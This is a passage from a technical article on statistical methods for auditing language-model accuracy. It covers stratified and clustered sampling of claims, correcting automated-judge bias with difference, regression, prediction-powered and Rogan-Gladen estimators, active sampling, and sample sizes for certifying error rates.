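The stratified estimate of the share of false claims is

0.90 × 12/400 + 0.03 × 70/100 + 0.07 × 20/100 = 0.062

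That is 6.2%, or 6,200 false claims. The standard error, from the same formula as for a map, is

√(0.90² × 0.03 × 0.97/399 + 0.03² × 0.70 × 0.30/99 + 0.07² × 0.20 × 0.80/99) = 0.0083

which gives a 95% margin of 1.6 percentage points and an interval from 4.6% to 7.8%.

Without the weights, the sample would give an error rate of 17% (102 in 600). The checker marked 3% of claims as contradicted, less than half the weighted estimate. Counting the unverifiable claims as false too would raise the checker's figure to 10%, well above the interval.

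The "contradicted" label has a user's accuracy of 70%, since 70 of the 100 claims checked under it were false. Its producer's accuracy is only 34%, because it covers 2.1 of the 6.2 percentage points of false claims. More false claims are marked "supported" than carry any other label. If the developer deleted every claim marked "contradicted", the false share of the remaining text would fall only to 4.2%, and about 900 true claims would also be lost.

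The "supported" stratum also accounts for about 86% of the variance. Each false claim found there represents 225 claims in the population, compared with 30 in the "contradicted" stratum and 70 in the "unverifiable" one. If people had found 15 false claims instead of 12 among the 400 sampled from the "supported" stratum, the estimate would have risen to 6.9%.

The auditors could have divided the 600 checks in other ways:

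| Allocation | Supported, contradicted, unverifiable | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | Left to chance | 0.98 points |
| Proportional | 540, 18, 42 | 0.85 points |
| Used in the example | 400, 100, 100 | 0.83 points |
| Neyman | 472, 42, 86 | 0.80 points |

Neyman allocation is only slightly better than the other designs for estimating the overall rate. It would leave 42 checks for the "contradicted" label, which would raise the standard error of that label's user's accuracy from 4.6 to 7.2 points. A developer who wants to know whether the label is accurate enough to trigger a warning to users would prefer the design in the example.

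All three stratified designs save less work than stratification did for deforestation. A simple random sample would need nearly 850 checks to match the example's precision, whereas in the deforestation case it would have needed almost three times as many pixels as the stratified sample. The savings are smaller because 3% of the claims the checker marks as supported are false. If only 0.5% of them were false, a simple random sample would have to be more than three times as large as the stratified one to match its precision.

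With 12 false claims among the 400 labelled "supported", the usual interval for that label's error rate is 1.3% to 4.7%. In simulations for *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) found that this kind of interval misses the true value too often when the proportion is close to 0 or 1 and the sample is small. Anglin recommends several alternatives, including the Wilson interval, which shifts the range towards 50% and here gives 1.7% to 5.2%.

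### Why claims in one answer carry less information

The auditors in the example drew claims individually from the whole log, so most of the 600 came from different answers. They could also have reached 600 checks by drawing 30 answers and checking all 20 claims in each. The checkers would then need to read only 30 conversations and could often use the same source for several claims.

But claims in one answer tend to fail together. An assistant that confuses two people with the same name will probably get the birthplace, the employer and the awards wrong in one go. Statisticians measure this resemblance by the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. It is 0 if claims from one answer are no more alike than claims from different answers, and 1 if all the claims in an answer are true or false together. For clusters of B units each, the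 variance grows by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (B − 1) × ρ

With 20 claims per answer and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9. Dividing 600 by 2.9 gives an effective sample size of about 207, meaning the 600 claims provide as much information as 207 drawn individually. For an error rate of 6.2%, the margin without strata grows from 1.9 to 3.3 points. Spreading the 600 claims over more answers recovers much of the lost precision. With five claims from each of 120 answers, the design effect is 1.4 and the effective sample size is about 429.

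Estimating the variation between answers from only 30 of them adds some further uncertainty. Anglin's correction for this would reduce 207 to about 190. Anglin also ran a simulation with 20 authors and about 30 texts each, where the true accuracy was about 90% and the correlation between texts by the same author was about 0.1. One type of interval that allowed for both effects contained the true accuracy 94.7% of the time, compared with 93.0% without the correction for the small number of authors.

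The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and auditors would need a pilot sample to measure it for their own system. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when models name individual people, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and found a higher correlation, 0.258, between answers to the same prompt. The design effect was 5.9, so the 2,400 answers gave about as much information as 407 independent ones. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) analysed votes from Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers. Arena users rarely submit the same prompt twice, and allowing for clustering by prompt hardly changed the standard errors.

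Auditors who sample several replies from one conversation should treat the conversation as the cluster, because errors can recur within it. Fan and colleagues found that between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in an assistant's first reply appeared again later in the conversation. When groups have very different error rates, auditors should also estimate the correlation within each group. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) points out that when models judge the same item repeatedly, pooling correct and incorrect items makes an accurate model's errors seem highly correlated. In the example above, the auditors would estimate the correlation separately within each verdict.

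### Lessons from knowledge graphs

Researchers working on knowledge graphs have dealt with the same trade-off for several years. A knowledge graph is a large database of facts stored as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Warsaw, capital of, Poland". Search engines and digital assistants draw on such databases. The facts resemble the claims in an answer, but they are already split and listed.

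Gao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Knowledge Graph Accuracy Evaluation*, proposed sampling facts in clusters, usually all the facts about one subject. This saves time because a checker has to identify each subject only once. In the cost model that later studies took from Gao and colleagues, a checker needs about 45 seconds to identify the person or thing an entry refers to, and then about 25 seconds to check each fact. Five facts about one subject take under three minutes, while five facts about different subjects take almost six.

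Auditors sample in two stages. They first choose subjects with probability proportional to the number of facts about each, then check a few facts at random from each chosen subject. A subject with 50 facts is ten times as likely to be chosen as one with 5, but each of its facts is then only a tenth as likely to be checked. These effects cancel out, so every fact has the same chance of selection, and the plain average of the subjects' accuracies is an unbiased estimate of overall accuracy. Checking only a few facts per subject also keeps the design effect small. Gao and colleagues reported that this approach cut annotation costs by up to 60% compared with earlier methods.

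Stratification has been harder, because auditors need a way to tell in advance which facts are likely to be wrong. Gao and colleagues tried the number of facts per subject, with mixed results. Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello (2026), in *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation*, used language models instead. Four open models voted on whether each fact was correct, and the researchers grouped subjects into strata by their average vote. Only human labels entered the estimate. The table shows the average number of facts that people had to check before the margin of error fell to 5 points:

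| Database | True accuracy | No strata | Random strata | Strata from model votes | Perfect strata |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NELL (sports facts) | 91% | 116 | 109 | 54 | 42 |
| DBpedia (varied topics) | 85% | 224 | 222 | 195 | 46 |
| FactBench (planted errors) | 28% | 252 | 252 | 200 | 102 |

The model votes reduced annotation time by 11% to 54%, depending on the database and the method of comparison. The saving was small on DBpedia because the votes explained only 6% of the variation in accuracy between subjects, compared with 35% on NELL. Random strata had almost no effect, as the theory predicts. The "perfect" strata use the true accuracy of each subject, which no auditor would know, and show how much more time a better checker could save.

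The models were poor at estimating accuracy directly. On DBpedia, DeepSeek-V3 accepted only 52% of the true facts, and the accuracy estimate from its votes was 47%, when the true figure was 85%. Llama 3.1's estimate for NELL was within 3 points of the true figure, but only because it wrongly accepted 57% of the false facts, which partly offset the true ones it rejected. Marchesin and colleagues gave the models no web access, and newer models with search would probably do better. Better votes would also improve the strata, though the only harm from bad votes is a more expensive audit.

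Marchesin and colleagues also tested the method on versions of YAGO, a database of more than 20 million facts, into which they had inserted errors. Having large models vote on every fact would have cost too much, so they trained small models to imitate the large models' votes on 50,000 facts, then used the small models to label the rest. People then needed to check 250 to 350 facts, depending on the error rate. This was 8% to 15% fewer than without strata. An auditor with a very large log of answers could save money in the same way.

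These audits continue until the margin of error is small enough, so the choice of interval affects when they stop. Marchesin and Silvello (2024), in *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Knowledge Graph Accuracy*, showed that the usual interval can have zero width, which would end an audit at once if the first batch contained no errors. They replaced it with a version of the Wilson interval that allows for strata and clusters, and later work uses Bayesian intervals.

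The stopping rule can also introduce a small bias. Marchesin and colleagues repeated their audits 1,000 times using strata based on model votes. Their estimates averaged 92% on NELL and 87% on DBpedia, while the true figures were 91% and 85%. This is probably because samples with few errors give narrower intervals, so audits that happen to draw few errors stop sooner. Auditors who want to certify a figure can avoid this bias by fixing the sample size in advance.

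### Where the analogy strains

An assistant may answer the same question differently each time, whereas a place has one kind of land cover on a given date. This variation does not affect an audit of last week's log, which covers only the answers users received, but it matters when auditors want to describe the model's general tendency. They can sample prompts and run each one several times, treating each prompt as a cluster. Repeated runs help only up to a point, after which new prompts would add more information. With the correlation found in *Who Gets Named*, any number of runs on 120 prompts would be equivalent to at most about 465 independent answers (120 divided by 0.258).

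The population also changes faster than land, so auditors would need to repeat the assessment more often than map makers do. They can also reuse less of their earlier work. They can use a claim's label to test a new checker on the same log, but unlike a map's reference labels, it cannot be used to test a new product, because a new assistant will write different claims. Nor can auditors of text count on the savings of up to 80% that Gao and colleagues reported for knowledge graphs that change over time, because most facts in an updated database were already there, while almost every claim in a new week's log is new.

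Omissions are the most serious difference. Every pixel belongs to some class, so a forest that the map misses is still in the sampling frame. A log contains every claim the assistant made, so auditors can estimate what share of the false claims a checker caught, but it does not contain the facts that the assistant wrongly left out. Suppose a user asks which medicines are unsafe to take with a certain drug, and the assistant correctly names five but omits a sixth. The omission could be dangerous even though every claim in the answer is true.

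To measure omissions, auditors need a separate definition of what a complete answer contains. They can draw a random sample of questions and have experts list the facts each answer needs before seeing what the assistant wrote. The producer's accuracy for required facts is then the share of the listed facts that appear in the answers. Fan and colleagues mention an earlier benchmark, KnowMT-Bench, that similarly compares answers with a list of "must-have" facts. The result depends on the experts, who may disagree about what is necessary, so auditors should publish the lists. The task is easier where an authoritative list exists, such as the interactions printed on a medicine's label.

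Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a model can lower its error rate by making fewer and less informative claims. They argue that checking the same number of claims from every response reduces this problem. This makes the samples more comparable, but an answer with five safe claims would still score perfectly, no matter what it left out.

### How far published work has gone

Several studies apply parts of the map protocol to a language model's answers, but no published audit appears to apply all of it. The full protocol would require a defined population of real outputs, a probability sample stratified by the checker's verdicts, independent reference labels, and a confusion matrix expressed as population shares with standard errors.

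*Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality* (Martinelli, Marchesin and Silvello, 2026) describes the study closest to a map assessment. Software had linked 11,184 mentions of diseases, bacteria, drugs and other terms in biomedical abstracts to entries in standard vocabularies. The researchers stratified the links by type of term, grouped identical terms into clusters and had experts check a random sample. They estimated that 91.5% of the links were correct, with a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points. Unlike in a map assessment, the strata were not based on the software's output, and the experts could see the link they were judging.

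Martinelli and colleagues report that clustering cut the experts' time by 29%, because a link took 13 seconds to check after another from the same cluster and 25 seconds otherwise. This saving assumes the same number of checks with and without clustering, not the same precision. The experts checked 2,749 links in just over 13 hours. At the same accuracy, about 120 links drawn individually would have given a margin of 5 points and taken about 50 minutes to check. Clustering cannot explain the whole difference, because even if every cluster had been entirely right or entirely wrong, the 1,044 clusters in the sample should have given a margin of about 1.7 points. The published interval therefore looks much too wide, and because the experts stopped only when it reached the target, they probably did far more work than they needed to.

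Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues come closer to the map makers' choice of strata in *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling*. They studied models that rate how relevant a document is to a search query, and used the model's own ratings as strata. In simulations on collections with existing human ratings, this reduced the number of human checks needed to estimate the model's average error by 12% to 76%. Adding the model's confidence in its rating raised the largest reduction to about 85%.

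Merlo and colleagues also used a formula for kappa that Stehman had developed for maps, but the results were worse. On one collection, over 85% of the documents were in the "irrelevant" stratum, and the stratified method needed more checks than simple random sampling for all three models. For one model, the estimates averaged 0.13 to 0.15, depending on the number of strata, while the true kappa was 0.21 and the target margin was 0.05. Map makers' guidelines advise against kappa, and the study did not estimate user's or producer's accuracy.

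Of these researchers, only Fan and colleagues examine answers written by a chatbot. They report, for example, that GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search had an average error rate of 38.2% on their deliberately difficult questions. An automated judge supplied the labels used to calculate that rate. People checked the judge only on the ten responses about research papers, where for 87.9% of claims it agreed with them about whether a source supported the content. Fan and colleagues used the human labels to assess the judge but not to correct the published error rates.

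## Combining human checks with an automated judge

An automated judge is a model that labels outputs as correct or incorrect in place of a person. It can label a whole log cheaply, but its mistakes carry over into any accuracy figure computed from its labels. Auditors can correct the figure with human reference labels for a small part of the log. The corrections available to them depend mainly on where the human labels come from.

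### The bias of an uncorrected judge

Two numbers describe the errors of a judge that answers yes or no. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of correct outputs that it accepts, which is the producer's accuracy of the "correct" class. Its false-positive rate, a, is the share of incorrect outputs that it accepts by mistake. If a share θ of all outputs are correct, the share the judge accepts is

q = sθ + a(1 − θ)

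Suppose the judge's sensitivity is 0.98 and its false-positive rate is 0.40. A model that is 90% accurate then scores 0.98 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.10, or 92.2%, and a model that is 70% accurate scores 80.6%. The weaker model's score is 10.6 points too high, and the 20-point gap between the models shrinks to 11.6.

This is hard to detect from the judge's agreement with people. On the 90% accurate model, the judge matches the reference label 94.2% of the time even though it misses 40% of the errors. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) describes a common practice in which researchers compare a judge with experts on a convenience sample and, if agreement is high enough, rely on the judge alone. They then discard the expert ratings, which they could have used to correct the result.

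*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge's raw score is too high when the true accuracy is below a/(1 − s + a) and too low when it is above. This threshold is 95.2% for the judge in the example and 75% for one with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.3. Lee and colleagues simulated the second judge on 1,000 outputs at a time, at different levels of true accuracy. At all but a few levels, the usual 95% interval around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy.

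### The difference and regression estimators

The difference estimator takes the judge's average over the whole audited population and adds the average correction that people made in a random sample:

θ̂ = q + (1/n) × Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)

Here yᵢ is 1 if the reference label of sampled output i is "correct" and 0 if "incorrect", ŷᵢ is the judge's label coded the same way, and n is the number of outputs that people checked. For the 90% accurate model, the judge's average is 92.2% and the correction averages −2.2 points over all possible samples. The estimate is therefore unbiased, as it would be with any judge, however inaccurate.

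For a simple random sample from N outputs, the variance is

Var(θ̂) = (1 − n/N) × Sₑ²/n

where Sₑ² is the variance of the judge's errors, yᵢ − ŷᵢ, across the population. The size of the average error does not enter the formula. If a judge that gives marks out of ten always gave exactly half a mark too much, one human check would reveal the whole bias and Sₑ² would be zero. Uncertainty comes only from errors that differ between outputs, because a sample may happen to contain too many or too few of them.

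In the example, the judge wrongly rejects 1.8% of all outputs and wrongly accepts 4%, which gives an error variance of 0.0575, compared with a variance of 0.09 for the reference labels. With 500 checks from a large log, the difference estimator has a standard error of 1.07 percentage points, compared with 1.34 for the human labels alone.

On a model that is 99% accurate, the same judge would mislabel 2.4% of outputs, when only 1% are wrong. The difference estimator would then need about 2.4 times as many human checks as an estimate that ignored the judge. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) gives the general condition. When people label only a small fraction of the outputs, the difference estimator helps only if the covariance between the judge's labels and the reference labels is more than half the variance of the judge's labels.

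The regression estimator avoids this loss by adjusting how much weight the judge gets:

θ̂ = ȳ + λ(q − q′)

Here ȳ is the share of correct outputs in the human-checked sample, and q′ is the share of that sample that the judge accepted. If the judge accepted 92.2% of the log but 94% of the sample, the auditors probably drew a slightly easy sample and should lower their estimate. The factor λ sets the size of this correction. With λ = 1 the formula is the difference estimator, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The variance is smallest when λ equals the covariance of the two sets of labels divided by the variance of the judge's labels. This best value of λ is 0.73 for the 90% accurate model, where the standard error falls to 1.02 points, and 0.23 for the 99% accurate model, where the judge now helps slightly.

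With the best λ, the variance is (1 − ρ²) times that of the human labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the reference labels. Kim uses this to plan studies. A study that would need n* human ratings without a judge still needs at least (1 − ρ²)n* with one, however many outputs the judge labels. The judge in the example agrees with people 94% of the time, but its ρ² is 0.42, so a study that would need 1,000 human labels without it would still need about 580.

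### Prediction-powered inference and its older names

Machine-learning researchers call the difference estimator prediction-powered inference (PPI), the name Angelopoulos and colleagues gave it in 2023. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that the formula is identical to one the survey statisticians Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published in 1976. The tuned version, PPI++, is the generalised regression estimator (GREG) from the survey literature. PPI's guarantee against bias from a poor model is therefore the same as that of model-assisted estimation.

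Survey statisticians rely on design-based inference, which treats only the selection of the sample as random, while PPI usually assumes that the data also come from a super-population. Under that assumption, the judge's average is a sample estimate too, which adds a term to the variance. In an audit of a log that the judge has labelled completely, the average is known and the extra term disappears.

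Mozer credits PPI with several additions. It covers quantities other than averages, such as quantiles and regression coefficients. It also makes λ an explicit choice, gives a formula for the best value, and comes with software that is easier to use than most survey packages. A later extension handles models trained on the same labels used to correct them. Mozer also recommends that PPI users adopt survey methods for allocating human checks and for testing whether a model's errors differ between groups.

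For a yes/no judge and a simple random sample, the regression estimator is also the estimator that map makers use when they sort a sample by map class afterwards. Let ȳ₁ be the share of correct outputs among the sampled ones that the judge accepted, and ȳ₀ the share among those it rejected. Then

λ = ȳ₁ − ȳ₀ (the slope of a regression on a yes/no variable)

ȳ = q′ȳ₁ + (1 − q′)ȳ₀

ȳ + λ(q − q′) = qȳ₁ + (1 − q)ȳ₀

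The last expression is the stratified estimator, with the judge's verdicts as strata. An auditor who already uses the map method therefore gains nothing by switching to PPI++ when the judge gives only yes/no verdicts. If the judge gives scores, auditors can use the extra information either through the regression or by making a stratum for each range of scores.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

In 1978 the epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen published a correction for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It solves the equation for q in reverse:

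θ̂ = (q − a)/(s − a)

In the example, (0.922 − 0.40)/0.58 gives 90%, and (0.806 − 0.40)/0.58 gives 70%. Auditors must estimate s and a from outputs with human labels. With m₁ correct and m₀ incorrect outputs in that calibration set, the approximate variance that Lee and colleagues use is

Var(θ̂) ≈ [q(1 − q)/N + θ² × s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² × a(1 − a)/m₀] / (s − a)²

The first term comes from the N outputs that the judge labelled and is negligible when the log is large. The other two come from the calibration set, so having the judge label more outputs does not reduce them.

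The correction becomes unstable as s approaches a because the judge then accepts nearly the same share of correct and incorrect outputs, so its score hardly depends on the model's accuracy. Dividing by s − a corrects for this weak dependence but also magnifies every error in q, s and a. With s − a = 0.58, an error of 1 percentage point in q becomes 1.7 points in the estimate. If the false-positive rate were 0.90 instead of 0.40, the same error would become 12.5 points. The estimate can even fall below 0% or exceed 100%, and Lee and colleagues cut their intervals off at those limits.

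Even with a fairly good judge, the Rogan-Gladen correction can be less precise than the human labels alone. Suppose the 500 human checks of the 90% accurate model are a random sample, with 450 correct outputs and 50 incorrect. The Rogan-Gladen estimate has a standard error of 1.57 percentage points, compared with 1.34 for the human labels alone and 1.02 for the regression estimator. It is less precise because it uses the sample only to estimate the judge's error rates and doesn't use the 90% accuracy observed in the sample.

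Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction beats using human labels alone. By their formula, a judge that is equally good at recognising correct and incorrect outputs must be right about 85% of the time if half the outputs are correct, and about 93% of the time if 90% are. They tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, and none met this condition, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier test, GPT-4.1-mini met it.

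Ruling out implausible values of s and a can also limit the instability. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the judge's error rates and the model's failure rate together, keeping the judge's rates within bounds derived from the human labels. This lowers the variance but introduces some bias if the bounds are wrong. That tradeoff may suit a developer who has few labels and wants a best guess. It is harder to justify in a certificate, whose stated margin should cover the error.

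### When each correction is valid

The difference and regression estimators need human labels from a random sample of the audited population itself. The regression estimator relies on ȳ₁ and 1 − ȳ₀, the user's accuracies of the judge's two labels. Medical statisticians call these predictive values, and they change with the population's error rate. In the example, outputs that the judge accepts are correct 95.7% of the time for the 90% accurate model and 85.1% of the time for the 70% accurate model, even though the judge accepts the same share of correct outputs and the same share of incorrect outputs from both.

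The table shows what happens if auditors calibrate on the 90% accurate model and apply the result to the 70% accurate one:

| Method | What they carry over | Estimate (true value 70%) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge score | Nothing | 80.6% |
| Difference estimator | Average correction of −2.2 points | 78.4% |
| Post-stratified estimator | User's accuracies | 81.6% |
| Rogan-Gladen | s and a | 70.0% |

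Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation. They held the true accuracy at 50% in the test data and varied it from 25% to 75% in the calibration data. Of the five estimators they compared, only Rogan-Gladen remained unbiased throughout, which is their main reason for preferring it despite its higher variance. Calibration sets are expensive, so developers tend to collect them once and reuse them on new data with a different share of errors.

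The Rogan-Gladen result holds only if s and a are the same in both places. If the judge accepted 50% of the weaker model's errors instead of 40%, its score would be 83.6% and the corrected estimate would be 75.2%. Using the same judge and prompt does not guarantee equal rates, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an answer's length or style may affect the judge. In data from *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), the judge Mistral Large accepted about 20% of one model's wrong answers in engineering and 66% in law.

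A random sample can also stop representing the population after it is drawn, if reviewers skip the outputs they find hardest. Song and colleagues show that this biases every method, including the one that uses only human labels. Changes to the judge can cause a similar problem. Mozer points out that companies often update their models without notice, so one version of the judge may label the human-checked outputs and another the rest of the log.

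Auditors should also not use the same labels to improve the judge and to correct it. Song and colleagues call this double-dipping, and in their tests on housing-price data it produced intervals that were too narrow and missed the true value too often. This could happen in an audit if someone rewrote the judge's prompt until the judge agreed with the reference labels. The judge would then seem more accurate on those outputs than on the rest of the log. Auditors can tune the judge on separate labels, or split their labels into parts and use each part to correct a version of the judge tuned on the others.

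### Sharing calibration between models

If a judge's error rates were the same for every model, developers could measure them once and compare any number of models without further human labels. Fiedler tested this on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with known answers. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B wrote out their reasoning, and a judge who couldn't see which option the model had chosen decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Fiedler estimated s and a from Qwen's answers to a random third of the questions and used them to correct both models' scores on the remaining questions.

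The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals. The last column corrects each model's measured accuracy with its own labels, at the same total labelling cost as the shared calibration.

| Subject and judge | True difference | Raw judge | Rogan-Gladen, shared | Regression (PPI++), separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |
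| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |
| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −0.8 (−8.3 to +6.0) |

In biology, the shared correction picked the wrong model with apparently high confidence and was less accurate than the raw scores. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. The correction attributed the resulting low score to wrong answers and estimated Gemma's accuracy at 24%, when it was 77%.

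Fiedler derives a formula for this bias. If the judge's rates are s and a for the calibration model, and differ by Δs and Δa for the model under test, the bias is approximately

[θ × Δs + (1 − θ) × Δa] / (s − a)

where θ is the true accuracy of the model under test. The division by s − a makes small mismatches matter. For maths with Mistral Large, both rates differed by only 6 points, yet the formula predicts an error of about −5.4 points in Gemma's accuracy, most of the −7.3 that occurred. Switching to PPI++ would not help, because Fiedler proves that with shared calibration, the value of λ that removes the bias turns it into the Rogan-Gladen correction.

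Calibrating the Rogan-Gladen estimator separately for each model removed the false confidence in biology, but the resulting estimates were almost uninformative. With Mistral Large, the interval for the difference ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points, even though the calibration used twice as many labels. The regression estimator did better because it gives a poor judge little weight and relies mainly on the human labels.

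Its biology estimates were still too high, and with Mistral Large as the judge, the interval did not contain the true difference. Chance may explain part of this, because even an unbiased method can miss by a wide margin on one random split. Both judges' results depend on the same random third of the questions, so the two biology rows are not independent evidence against the method.

Fiedler recommends reporting s − a for each model, with an interval, and the difference in s − a between models. In biology, these figures clearly showed that a shared correction was unsafe. In maths, the intervals for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction still produced a gap between two nearly equal models. An interval that includes zero is therefore not enough to justify a shared correction, especially when the models are close. The check also requires human labels for every model, which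 cancels part of the reduction in labelling that made shared calibration attractive.

The difference estimator can fail in a similar way if auditors pool the human labels from two models and apply one average correction to both. The correction cancels out when they subtract one model's score from the other's, so in the earlier example the estimated gap would stay at 11.6 points instead of 20, however many labels they collected. Mozer describes this problem for experiments in which a model marks essays from a treatment group and a control group, and recommends a separate correction for each group. Similarly, if an audit reports accuracy by topic, one correction for the whole log may leave every topic's figure biased.

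### Checking doubtful outputs more often

Auditors can also use the judge to decide which outputs people should check. In active inference, which Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, introduced, each output gets its own inclusion probability πᵢ, and outputs on which the judge is unsure get a higher one. The estimator is

θ̂ = (1/N) × Σ [ŷᵢ + (ξᵢ/πᵢ)(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)]

The sum runs over the whole population, and ξᵢ is 1 if people check output i and 0 if they do not. Because ξᵢ equals 1 with probability πᵢ, the ratio ξᵢ/πᵢ averages 1, and the expected correction for each output equals the judge's error on it. The estimate is therefore unbiased even if the judge's confidence is meaningless.

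The variance is smallest when πᵢ is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error. For a yes/no judge, that is the square root of the chance that its label is wrong. Neyman allocation uses a similar square root. For yes/no questions, Zrnic and Candès instead make πᵢ proportional to the judge's stated chance of error, without the square root, and then usually mix it with uniform sampling.

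The mixing matters a lot. Suppose a log holds 100,000 outputs and people can check about 1,000. The judge assigns a 0.1% chance of error to 90,000 of them and a 30% chance to the other 10,000. The table gives the standard error of the estimated accuracy if these chances are right, and if the judge is overconfident and 2% of the 90,000 actually contain errors. It assumes a separate random draw for each output.

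| Inclusion probability | Stated chances right | Judge overconfident |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.55 points | 0.69 points |
| Proportional to stated chance of error | 0.55 points | 2.36 points |
| Half of each of the above | 0.27 points | 0.63 points |
| Proportional to its square root | 0.26 points | 0.72 points |

Sampling in proportion to the stated chance of error gains nothing here, even if the judge's stated chances are accurate. With the overconfident judge, it fails badly. People would check only about 29 of the 90,000 "certain" outputs, and each would represent 3,090 others. In more than half of audits, they would find none of the 1,800 errors among the "certain" outputs. In most of the rest, they would find one or two, and each error found would move the estimate by about 3 points. As with missed deforestation on a map, the interval would also be misleadingly narrow when people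 found none of these errors.

Mixing in uniform sampling prevents this by giving every item a minimum probability of selection. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) use the data to choose the mixture. They first collect some human labels to estimate where the judge makes errors, then pick the mixture that performs best when that estimate is assumed to be off in the least favorable plausible way. In large samples, the ideal mixture is never worse than either uniform or fully active sampling.

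They tested the mixture on three text-labelling tasks, including estimating how many news headlines contain misinformation, using GPT-4o's stated confidence in its own labels. Sampling by that confidence alone often gave wide intervals. The mixture was essentially never worse than either alternative and sometimes clearly better than both.

A separate random draw for each output also makes the total number of checks unpredictable. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (Skalnes and Oberst, 2026) shows that this is a statistical problem as well as a practical one. If the judge is wrong in the same direction on most outputs, most extra checks add a correction of the same sign, so the estimate shifts with the number of checks. A constant error would cancel out if the sample size were fixed. The paper's method keeps the chosen inclusion probabilities but allows only samples of the planned size.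 In a simulation with uniform probabilities and a biased predictor, it reduced the typical error by 30%.

Badly chosen sampling probabilities can increase error even when the sample size is fixed. Skalnes and Oberst took survey data on approval of Donald Trump's political messaging and distorted the predictor so that it estimated approval at 65%, when the true figure was 30%. With the sample size fixed, sampling according to this predictor's uncertainty gave errors 86% larger than simple random sampling. They advise auditors with such a biased predictor to sample uniformly or use a different model to set the probabilities.

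## Sample sizes for certifying an accuracy claim

An estimate of accuracy has a margin of error on both sides. Auditors who certify that accuracy is at least some level need to limit the chance of passing a system that falls short of it. In the earlier audit of 100,000 claims, auditors estimated that 93.8% were true. That estimate does not justify certifying "at least 93%", because a system slightly below 93% could easily have produced the same sample.

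Auditors therefore use a one-sided lower confidence bound, which lies below the true accuracy in 95% of repeated audits. For a large sample, the bound is about 1.645 standard errors below the estimate. The multiplier is smaller than the usual 1.96 because the whole 5% risk of error is on one side. With a standard error of 0.83 percentage points, the bound is 92.4%, so the auditors could certify an accuracy of at least 92% but not 93%.

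This guarantee holds only if auditors fix the procedure before they see any results, including the sample size, the definition of an error and the treatment of claims that nobody can settle. They also need a rule for what happens after a failed audit. A system just below the required level has about a 5% chance of passing one audit. If its developer commissions ten audits and publishes the best, the chance of at least one pass is about 40%.

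Certifying a score can require different observations from estimating it. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a test of 880 coding tasks and five planned runs of each. If a model's five runs of each task always agree, one run per task gives the exact score for all 4,400 runs. But an evaluator who has seen only one run per task cannot know that the others agree, so an interval with guaranteed 95% coverage must, for some such models, be at least about one percentage point wide on average. Running a random 220 tasks a second time tests the agreement directly. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, this design gave narrower intervals than uniform random sampling with the same number of outputs (1,100) for 15 of 16 model configurations. The median reduction in width was 30.6%.

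### The zero-error rule

The simplest acceptance rule passes a system only if every sampled claim is true. If a share p of all claims are false, each random draw has a chance 1 − p of being true, and the chance that n draws are all true is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditors want this chance to be no more than 5% when p is at the limit they are certifying against. Solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

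rounded up to a whole number. For small p this is close to 3/p:

| Error rate to certify | Checks needed, all without an error |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 |
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

The size of the log matters little unless the log is small. In a log of 1,000 claims, a 1% error rate means ten false claims, and 258 checks without an error are enough to rule out ten or more.

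An automated checker does not replace human checks, because only human checks can show that it worked. Suppose a developer deletes every claim that the checker flags before publishing an answer. The audit then samples only claims the checker accepted, and certifying an error rate below 1% by the zero-error rule still requires people to check 299 of them. A good checker makes the system more likely to pass.

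### How often a good system fails

The zero-error rule is cheap for the auditors but hard on the developer. A system with an error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would get through 299 checks without an error only 22% of the time. Auditors can allow a few errors if they check more claims. To allow up to c errors, they need the smallest n for which

Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ ≤ 0.05

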